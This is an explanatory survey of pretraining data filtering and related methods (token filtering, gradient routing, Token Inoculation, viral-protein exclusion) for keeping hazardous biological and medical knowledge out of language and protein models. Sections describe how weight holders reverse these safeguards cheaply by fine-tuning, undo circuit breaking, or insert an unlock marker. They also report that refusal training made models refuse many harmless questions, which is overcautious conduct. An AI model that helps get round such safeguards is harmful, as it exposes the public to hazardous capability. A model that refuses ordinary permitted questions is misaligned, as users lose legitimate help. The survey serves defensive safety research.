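### What "tamper-resistant" means

On the EleutherAI blog, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered baseline after tampering. They distinguish this from being tamper-robust. They do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

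This definition is fairly undemanding, because a model that has regained most of the missing knowledge still meets it. The result also does not show what would happen after 305 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. The first description emphasises that the filtered models were still behind, and the second that the gap was closing within a budget many people could afford.

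A stricter approach is to count how much training a filtered model needs to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi did this for medicine and found that it took about 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of the number used in pretraining. The biology experiment used 305 million tokens, which is about 3,000 times as many and equal to 0.055% of its pretraining tokens.

This difference may arise mainly because they measured how well a model predicts medical text. Much of that ability depends on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn long before it learns the facts. Their models were also much smaller. A claim that a filter resists training on a certain number of tokens is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

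Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared how much training a model needs to catch up on a subject with how much it needs to learn the subject from scratch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text after cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their normal share. The model correctly predicted 52% of Rust terms, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training it on unfiltered text, and it closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

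The model's ability to write Rust recovered too. At first, 18% of its attempts at short programming tasks were valid enough to run (they "compiled"), compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of its original total, the figures were 37% and 41%. The researchers also trained smaller models without documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of these twelve models closed half of the gap with unfiltered models using only 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as a model needs when learning it from scratch.

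Marosi and Antal attribute this to what models learn from the rest of the data. They trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. When these models faced a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training. The models trained without checks did not reliably recognise which replies were legal, but they had already learned what a good reply looks like. Marosi and Antal conclude that a filter delays a capability, and that models need less data to regain it as they improve, because they learn more from the remaining text.

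If so, the prospects for filtering frontier models are worse than the 6.9-billion-parameter results suggest, because frontier models learn much more from the data that remains. But the size of the effect must depend on the subject. Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, which stayed in the data. In a control experiment with the chess models, the researchers replaced the correct replies to check with an arbitrary rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn that rule as to learn the real one. Facts about a particular virus may be more like the arbitrary rule than like Rust.

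Some evidence goes against this more hopeful reading. A country's capital is also an isolated fact, and late in training 7-billion-parameter models learned capitals with as little as 1–2% of the tokens needed from scratch. But the researchers had left the capitals in the text the models read and had only stopped the models from learning to predict them, which is a milder treatment than deleting the documents.

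The same experiments support the main comparison in the biology study. Keeping knowledge out of a model seems to last longer than removing it afterwards, although neither lasts very long against someone with plenty of suitable text. Chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach a given level as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. The ratio was similar for molecular notation, at 4 to 11. It was much less consistent for a grammatical skill in web text, where the removal methods had weakened the skill less.

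The reason filtering's effect lasts longer is less certain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports short retests of the released biology models, in which the filtered model's slower relearning could disappear or reverse without any change in the models' knowledge. Missing information alone may therefore not explain why the effect lasts longer.

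### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers draw on both the prompt and what the model already knows. These were the easiest conditions for retrieval, since each prompt contained exactly the right abstract and nothing misleading.

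Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text regardless of its source. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples and manipulation of the model's internal activity better than filtering alone.

Even filtering and circuit breaking together failed once the models were trained further and given a helpful abstract, probably because the training undid the circuit breaking and the abstract supplied what the filter had removed. Anyone who holds the weights can do both. A company that hosts a model can refuse to fine-tune it on hazardous text, so combining the safeguards should be more useful for hosted models.

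### False facts and active suppression

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. They reasoned that a model trained on false information about a subject might be even harder to retrain than one that had learned nothing about it. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazard-related papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the papers drastically and filled them with references to school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

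The attempt failed. On multiple-choice tests, the models learned slightly more slowly during later tampering, but on the other tests the false documents did not help and often raised the models' scores. This was surprising because false statements should not teach true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them guess. They also think the models never formed a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude had rewritten each document separately and the errors were inconsistent. An earlier Anthropic experiment changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so the idea may work with more careful preparation.

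Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a different use for the removed documents. They trained on the filtered corpus as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This technique, called gradient ascent, tends to damage a model's general abilities when researchers apply it after pretraining.

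Here active suppression did little general damage and made the models much harder to retrain, and the effect grew with model size. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed three times as many medical tokens to catch up as one that had only been filtered. The largest, with about a billion, needed 20 times as many. Adding a standard unlearning method after pretraining raised the number of tokens needed at that size only about 1.5-fold. Active suppression did increase the largest model's error on biology somewhat more, by 0.59 instead of 0.44.

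Even with a twentyfold difference, the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 0.01% of its pretraining data. The trend with model size is more interesting than that figure, but it was measured on four models, all far smaller than a frontier model, with medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

### What it costs to reverse a filter

The computing cost of reversing the filter is low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one full tampering run from the biology study takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 at current rental prices, and that reversing the filter costs under $100. Pretraining one of the study's models took about 15,600 chip-hours. The paper assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and notes that some people would lack the skill to fine-tune a language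 model.

O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is data, though they do not dispute that computing is cheap. Because WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, they infer that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

The $200,000 is a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. It covers subjects other than biology, and it includes test questions, which an attacker would not need, as well as the datasets. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical and biological research, so the expense was largely for expert judgement about which papers matter and what to ask about them. However, someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous methods, rather than WMDP's harmless proxies, would need to recognise those methods and might not find them written down in one place.

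The $100 estimate therefore applies to someone who already has the right documents, and who may not need the model much. The larger estimate is closer to the cost for someone who doesn't have them. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on a hazardous dataset relates to how much a model learns from it. An experiment could measure this by tampering with a filtered model using datasets ranging in quality from the results of a careless keyword search to an expert's selection. If the careless search worked nearly as well, the difficulty of finding the right data would offer little protection.

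## Experiments on single tokens, model size and isolated knowledge

A filter that judges whole documents often removes useful text or lets hazardous passages through. Rathi and Radford avoided this by filtering individual tokens. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and tried to prevent them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology and other subjects.

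Medical text was spread widely across the web corpus. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in about 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents therefore discarded as much non-medical text as medical text, and still left scattered medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

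### Two ways to filter a token

In the sentence "She took some ibuprofen and went back to work", a classifier might label "ibuprofen" as medical. With loss masking, the model reads the word but is not trained to predict it. Token removal also replaces the word with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about ibuprofen from seeing it in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

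Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both kinds of filter did equal damage to the models' medical knowledge, the token filters did less damage to their knowledge of biology.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these sets and on the medical subjects in MMLU, but matched it on the subjects that filtering was meant to preserve. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

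The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Document filtering made the answers somewhat worse. Token filtering made them three or four times less relevant and coherent, and correct far less often. The paper gives a factor of 10 for correctness in its main text and up to 20 in a figure caption, so only the rough size of the effect is certain. One token-filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and peer pressure.

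### Labelling millions of tokens

Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They used one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, in three steps:

1. Language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
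2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

They then used the labels to train a classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. Whether a word such as "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on the words on either side of it, so the classifier combined two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. A pair with 61 million parameters each reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web text. ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used to classify documents, scored 0.812 on the same task, though it is more than three times the pair's size. The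 final, larger version of the classifier scored 0.894.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) labels tokens differently, by comparing the predictions of two models, one trained to be unsafe and the other to be useful. This method resembles the holdout loss that Chen and colleagues tried on whole documents, but is designed for fine-tuning data.

### Compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes far more computation late in training than early on. Rathi and Radford therefore converted losses into computation:

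compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss in the forget domain

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which is 5.5 (√30) times smaller. For a slowdown of 7,000, the factor is about 84 and the equivalent model has 22 million parameters.

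That is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the measured curve beyond its smallest model, and is best read as "thousands". The measure also favours token filtering. A model that is never trained to predict medical words learns to give them all very low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it has learned something about medicine from the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem for loss masking, and tested the largest models on questions partly for that reason.

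The trend matters more than the exact figure. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, and token filtering worked better at every size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* treats as an open question whether the same holds for models of biological sequences.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the annealing data, because there is less of it to check, would therefore lose most of the benefit.

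### Recovering the knowledge, and refusing without it

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that randomises a model's internal activity on hazardous text, to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more tokens than the RMU model to recover:

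- 1.5 times as many after document filtering
- 3 times as many after loss masking
- 13 times as many after token removal

RMU looked strongest before fine-tuning, with a loss about three times that of token removal, but most of the effect disappeared within a few steps. The result for document filtering is much weaker than the tenfold advantage over other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They used larger models, a different unlearning method and questions about biology, so the two results are not directly comparable. The filtered models' lead over RMU widened with size, but with every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to recover the removed knowledge.

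A developer may also want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions instead of inventing answers. This might be difficult because the model has never learned what the dangerous subject looks like. To test this, the researchers trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

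Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models only had to learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than recognising toxic text, which mostly consists of ordinary words. But the token-filtered models were poor at telling one part of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted different rules for two filtered subjects could not rely on this method.

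### What errors in the labels cost

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels about 11% of the time. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models on the result. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Once the labels were poor, further errors did less harm.

A developer can partly compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes far more text. Suppose a corpus has 1 million medical tokens and 100 million others, and an aggressive filter removes 99.9% of the medical tokens and half of the rest, leaving 1,000 medical tokens and 50 million others. A large enough model can learn most of what it needs from the 50 million, but will struggle to learn medicine from the 1,000. In the experiments, where the largest model had only 521 million parameters,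 heavier filtering moved larger models towards poor medical and good general performance, but it also made every model worse overall than lighter filtering did. The method therefore suits a developer with data and computation to spare.

Precise labels matter less for training the classifier. Token classifiers were only slightly worse when Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and each token took the label of the sentence or document it was in. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels became more accurate than the weak one, but a document classifier did not. These results are encouraging for real hazards, for which a sparse autoencoder may lack suitable features.

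Finer labels do not help with every method, however. Glarou and Jaggi used gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. The damage was more confined to medicine when they applied it only to medical tokens, but the subject was harder to relearn when they applied it to whole documents. They think noise in the token labels may be part of the reason, and point out that the best text for suppressing a subject need not be the text that a filter should remove.

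### Could a very capable model learn from what slips through?

In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but the trend might reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, so a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

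Frontier training sets are so large that even an accurate filter may miss a large amount of hazardous text. If 0.01% of a corpus of 20 trillion tokens is hazardous, a filter with 98% recall still leaves 40 million hazardous tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a training set to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, larger models need more accurate filters for the same protection. The comparison is imperfect because attackers write poisoned documents to have as much effect as possible, whereas a missed virology paper may contribute little by itself.

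Labelling could also become harder. Rathi and Radford used models to label text that were far more capable than the ones they were training. A frontier developer would have to rely on labels from a model equal to or weaker than the one it is training.

The one consolation they see is that a model would need to reason at length to work out missing knowledge, which would give a monitoring system much more to detect than a short question and answer. This helps a company that hosts its model, but not one that has published the weights.

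### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text. In gradient routing, a technique from 2024, the model is trained on that text, but the developer tries to confine what it learns from the text to particular parameters, which can later be deleted. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters after each batch of text. Normally these adjustments can change every parameter, but with gradient routing, text labelled as hazardous changes only the parameters set aside for it.

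Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It treats text in three ways:

- For text confidently labelled as belonging to the forget domain, only the set-aside parameters change.
- For text confidently labelled as harmless, the set-aside parameters are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds normally.

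After training, the researchers zero out the set-aside parameters. Once these parameters have begun to specialise during training, hazardous text that nobody has labelled tends to change them more than the others, even though nothing forces it to. The researchers call this absorption, and it is the main reason the method is useful.

The researchers measured leakage by training models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be forgotten. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside parameters, the largest model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. With a filter it would be 100%, because a filter has no effect on text it misses. Leakage fell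 as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is the opposite of what the poisoning research would suggest for filters.

Separating two languages is unusually easy, since they share few words. The researchers therefore also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

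| Knowledge | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 95% | about 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

A 95% penalty is a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown. SGTM therefore removed considerably more biology than the weak filter, but did more damage to neighbouring subjects. The filters also improved general knowledge because other articles replaced the removed ones, while SGTM slightly increased the compute needed to learn it. Shilov and colleagues adjusted the losses so that a model would not appear to lack biological knowledge merely because it gave biological words a very low probability.

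The isolation held up under further training about as well as filtering did. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model, 92 million for the strictly filtered one and 13 million for the RMU model. Part of the SGTM model's small lead over the weakly filtered model came from being slightly worse overall. When the researchers started from filtered models with equal general knowledge, the SGTM model recovered at about the same speed as the weakly filtered one.

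### Several versions from one training run

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds one small module per subject to each layer of the model. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

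Training on virology papers switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared parameters only about half the time. Training on general text always updates the shared parameters and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off.

To measure the result, the researchers used the compute ratio:

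compute ratio = s(final loss of the model being tested) / s(final loss of the baseline)

Here s(ℓ) is the number of training steps after which an unfiltered baseline of the same size reaches loss ℓ on a given subject. The researchers obtained it by fitting a curve to about 100 measurements made during the baseline's training:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, which gives s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.5 on virology. A filtered model ends with a loss of 2.6, which the baseline reached after 6,000 steps, so the filtered model's compute ratio is 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for knowledge the model should keep and 0 for knowledge it should lack.

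Filtering would take five training runs to produce five versions of a model, one with no specialist subject and four with one each. GRAM produces all five in one run, using a fifth of the compute. In models with 800 million parameters, the results were close to those of five separately filtered models. Switching on several modules at once did not noticeably weaken any of them, so four modules could provide up to 16 combinations.

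A simpler method did about as well on most of these tests. The researchers trained one model on general text only, then added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, for each subject. The method used no more compute than a single normal training run. Its main weaknesses were that the adapters interfered with each other when combined and that, like filtering, it relied on accurate labels.

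### Model size and missing labels in the GRAM experiments

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. As models grew, the compute ratio fell for the filtered subjects and stayed near 1 for the retained ones. GRAM showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps them predict text on any subject, while larger models gain more from specialist text, which a filter can remove.

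This supports Rathi and Radford's finding with a different design and somewhat larger models, but the evidence is weaker for the largest models because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to retain. They attribute this to changing how they combined gradients without making a needed change to another setting.

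Filtered models and GRAM models also appeared harder to retrain at larger sizes. However, the researchers always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data, and an attacker might well use more.

When the researchers hid half of the labels, filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text. The models therefore learned the forbidden subjects from it, and their compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 instead of 0.99. Absorption again seems the likely explanation, though the researchers have not tested it directly.

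Hiding the labels at random probably made absorption easier, because the unlabelled virology papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a forum post with laboratory advice, and a module trained on papers may not absorb those as well. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its labels were naturally imperfect.

Even 0.60 corresponds to only about a 1.7-fold compute slowdown, compared with the 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering, but the tests differed. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the entire corpus and stripped non-medical words from their test text. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so web pages about viruses presumably stayed in the general data, and they scored complete papers, which contain much ordinary scientific English. They also compared each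 model with an earlier point in the training of a model of the same size, rather than with a smaller model that had finished training. Estimates of how much knowledge a filter removes therefore mean little without these details.

Gradient routing can also target behaviour instead of knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with one adapter to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, training leaves the first adapter unchanged and doubles the adjustment to the second, so that the total adjustment to the model stays the same.

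### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the knowledge in the model and try to control when it appears. They think a model refuses more precisely if it retains the knowledge it is meant to withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on hazard-related biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence that scores as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer dangerous questions correctly when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company hosting the model controls the marker and leaves it out for ordinary users.

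In Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the guessing rate because refusals count as wrong answers. Average accuracy on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training reduced the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but lowered the MMLU average to 47.9% because the model refused so many harmless questions.

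The model still contained the knowledge. In a separate test that imitated a real chat service, it answered 10.1% of the WMDP questions correctly without the marker and 80.4% when the company's software supplied it. Users could not unlock the knowledge by typing the marker into their own questions, which made the model refuse slightly more often. But the model also refused many harmless questions, including 30% of the virology questions in MMLU when the researchers asked for written answers instead of a choice of letters.

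Lee and colleagues designed Token Inoculation for hosted models and exclude attackers who hold the weights. Such an attacker could insert the marker. The method is closer to a more selective form of refusal training than to filtering, because it changes how likely the model is to answer and not its capability.

### Who gets the knowledge, and what happens if the separation fails

Rathi and Radford suggest training a filtered model for the public, then teaching the removed knowledge to a copy for trusted users who need it. They expect the teaching step to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. The difference must come mainly from the developer's better data and resources, because both start from the same filtered model and need to teach it the same subject.

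Isolating sensitive knowledge in removable modules is a more direct approach. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, but with removable modules the public version could lack the sensitive knowledge altogether, and a hospital could receive a model with virology knowledge but not cybersecurity knowledge.

However, isolating knowledge is only worthwhile if the version for trusted users is good enough. In Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia experiment, the complete SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion, so trusted users would also have received a model that was poor at the subject. Looser separation reduced this penalty to 30% but made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. GRAM handled this trade-off better in its own tests, where performance on retained subjects stayed close to the baseline.

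The methods also fail differently. If a filter misses hazardous documents, every copy of the model learns from them. Gradient routing should limit that damage, but unlike filtering alone, it requires the developer to create and keep a complete, working model that contains all the dangerous knowledge. Someone who steals that model can use the knowledge without further training, and a software error that switches on the wrong module could expose it to the public.

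For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the modules before publishing, which leaves attackers with roughly the same task as a filtered model would. Switching the modules off in software would not be enough, since anyone with the complete weights could switch them on again. Isolation is more useful to a company that hosts its model, keeps accurate records of its trusted users and protects its weights well. A company that doubts its own security has good reason to prefer deletion.

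Neither approach works well when the harmful and useful abilities are nearly the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases with any method. They also do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation, which matters in practice because every frontier model goes through both before release.

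## Experiments with biological sequence models

Hazardous data is easier to filter out when developers train models on proteins or DNA than when they train on text. Databases usually record which organism each sequence came from, so developers can remove viral sequences by label, while a text filter has to estimate which documents are hazardous.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a computer can store it as a string of letters. DNA needs only four letters. Protein and genome models learn from these strings much as language models learn from text. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learns by filling in letters hidden at random, while Evo 2, a genome model, learns by predicting the next letter. Evolution tends to remove changes that break a protein, so a model that recognises plausible sequences can often predict which mutations are harmful, even though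 its training data doesn't include explanations of what the sequences do. Some models can also generate new sequences.

### Why developers leave out viruses

Developers usually release biological sequence models with open weights. Most are much smaller than frontier language models, which makes them easy to share and adapt. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models let other researchers examine, reproduce and build on the work. The team also published Evo 2's training data, and the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports more than 48,000 downloads of the data.

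Developers of open biological sequence models rely on the choice of training data because open release rules out most other safeguards. The main fear is that someone could use such a model to design a dangerous virus. The New York Times (2026) reported that scientists at the Arc Institute had used the Evo model to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 genomes they built, 16 produced working viruses. These closely resemble a natural virus that is harmless to people, but nobody had previously used AI to create new viruses.

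Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data, but kept those of bacteriophages. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers removed proteins found only in viruses and proteins associated with the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. ESM3-open is the public version of a protein model whose largest version, with 98 billion parameters, remains closed. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the Evo series as one of only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards of this kind.

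Both teams reported that the exclusions worked. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly any worse on other proteins. Brixi and colleagues found three signs of the same effect in Evo 2:

- It predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses badly.
- Its scores for mutations in human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.
- When testers tried to make it write proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

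However, there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, so the tests show that the model performs poorly on viruses but not how well it would have performed without filtering. ESM-2's developers did not filter out viruses, yet that model performs worse on viral proteins than many other protein models.

### Five model sizes and four filters

In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which made the missing comparison between models trained from scratch with and without viral proteins. They trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The full dataset had almost 50 million proteins, each representing a group of similar ones.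 They tested four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did.

| Proteins removed | Number | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

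At 3 billion parameters, the researchers could afford only the two widest filters. They tested the models in three ways.

The first test was how well a model predicts a hidden amino acid in proteins it has not seen. The second was how well it predicts the effect of a mutation. For this, the model gives each mutation a score:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an amino acid at that position. The researchers compared the ranking of these scores with rankings from laboratory experiments, 31 on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third test, the researchers checked whether they could tell from the model's internal activity which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

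The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins. Loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the model assigns the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. The changes in correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. In the folding test, precision on viral proteins also fell, by 2.8 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed at any model size in the first two tests, and it rose slightly for the largest models in the folding test.

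Filtering mattered more in larger models because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they grew. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter but only 0.071 with one. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (plausible range 13–60%), and 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective with size in language models.

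### One virus family accounts for most of the loss

The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, so its loss had the most room to rise.

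Mutation prediction followed a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, and retroviruses were the only family in which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any decline. Those six experiments account for just over half of the total fall across the 31 viral experiments. The average fall on the other 25 was about 0.07. On nine experiments with the family that includes influenza, the fall was 0.018.

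The average increase in loss is therefore a poor guide to how well filtering protects against any particular virus. At 650 million parameters, 82% of the increase came from human-infecting viruses that are not on the government control lists the researchers used. Listed pathogens other than influenza A contributed about 5%, although they made up almost 10% of the test proteins. Filtering might reduce performance on these viruses more in a more capable protein model.

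The narrowest filter was surprisingly effective. In a model with 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, while the widest filter, which removed 42 times as many proteins, raised it by 0.161. The wider filter's advantage grew with model size. Filters that removed only some virus families hardly changed predictions for the remaining families.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. They stopped at 150,000 training steps, whereas ESM-2's developers used 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training might have produced a larger effect. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm, and there is no accepted way to convert the scores into a level of biological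 risk.

### How cheaply the performance came back

Further training on the removed proteins brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' average performance on the first two tests. The most expensive case, amino-acid prediction at 3 billion parameters, took $47–79 of computing. The same result cost about $15 at 650 million parameters. The extra training slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins.

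These costs are close to the estimate for reversing O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, but good data is much easier to find here. Most of the relevant protein data is public and already labelled by organism, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably excluded the cost of finding it from their estimate.

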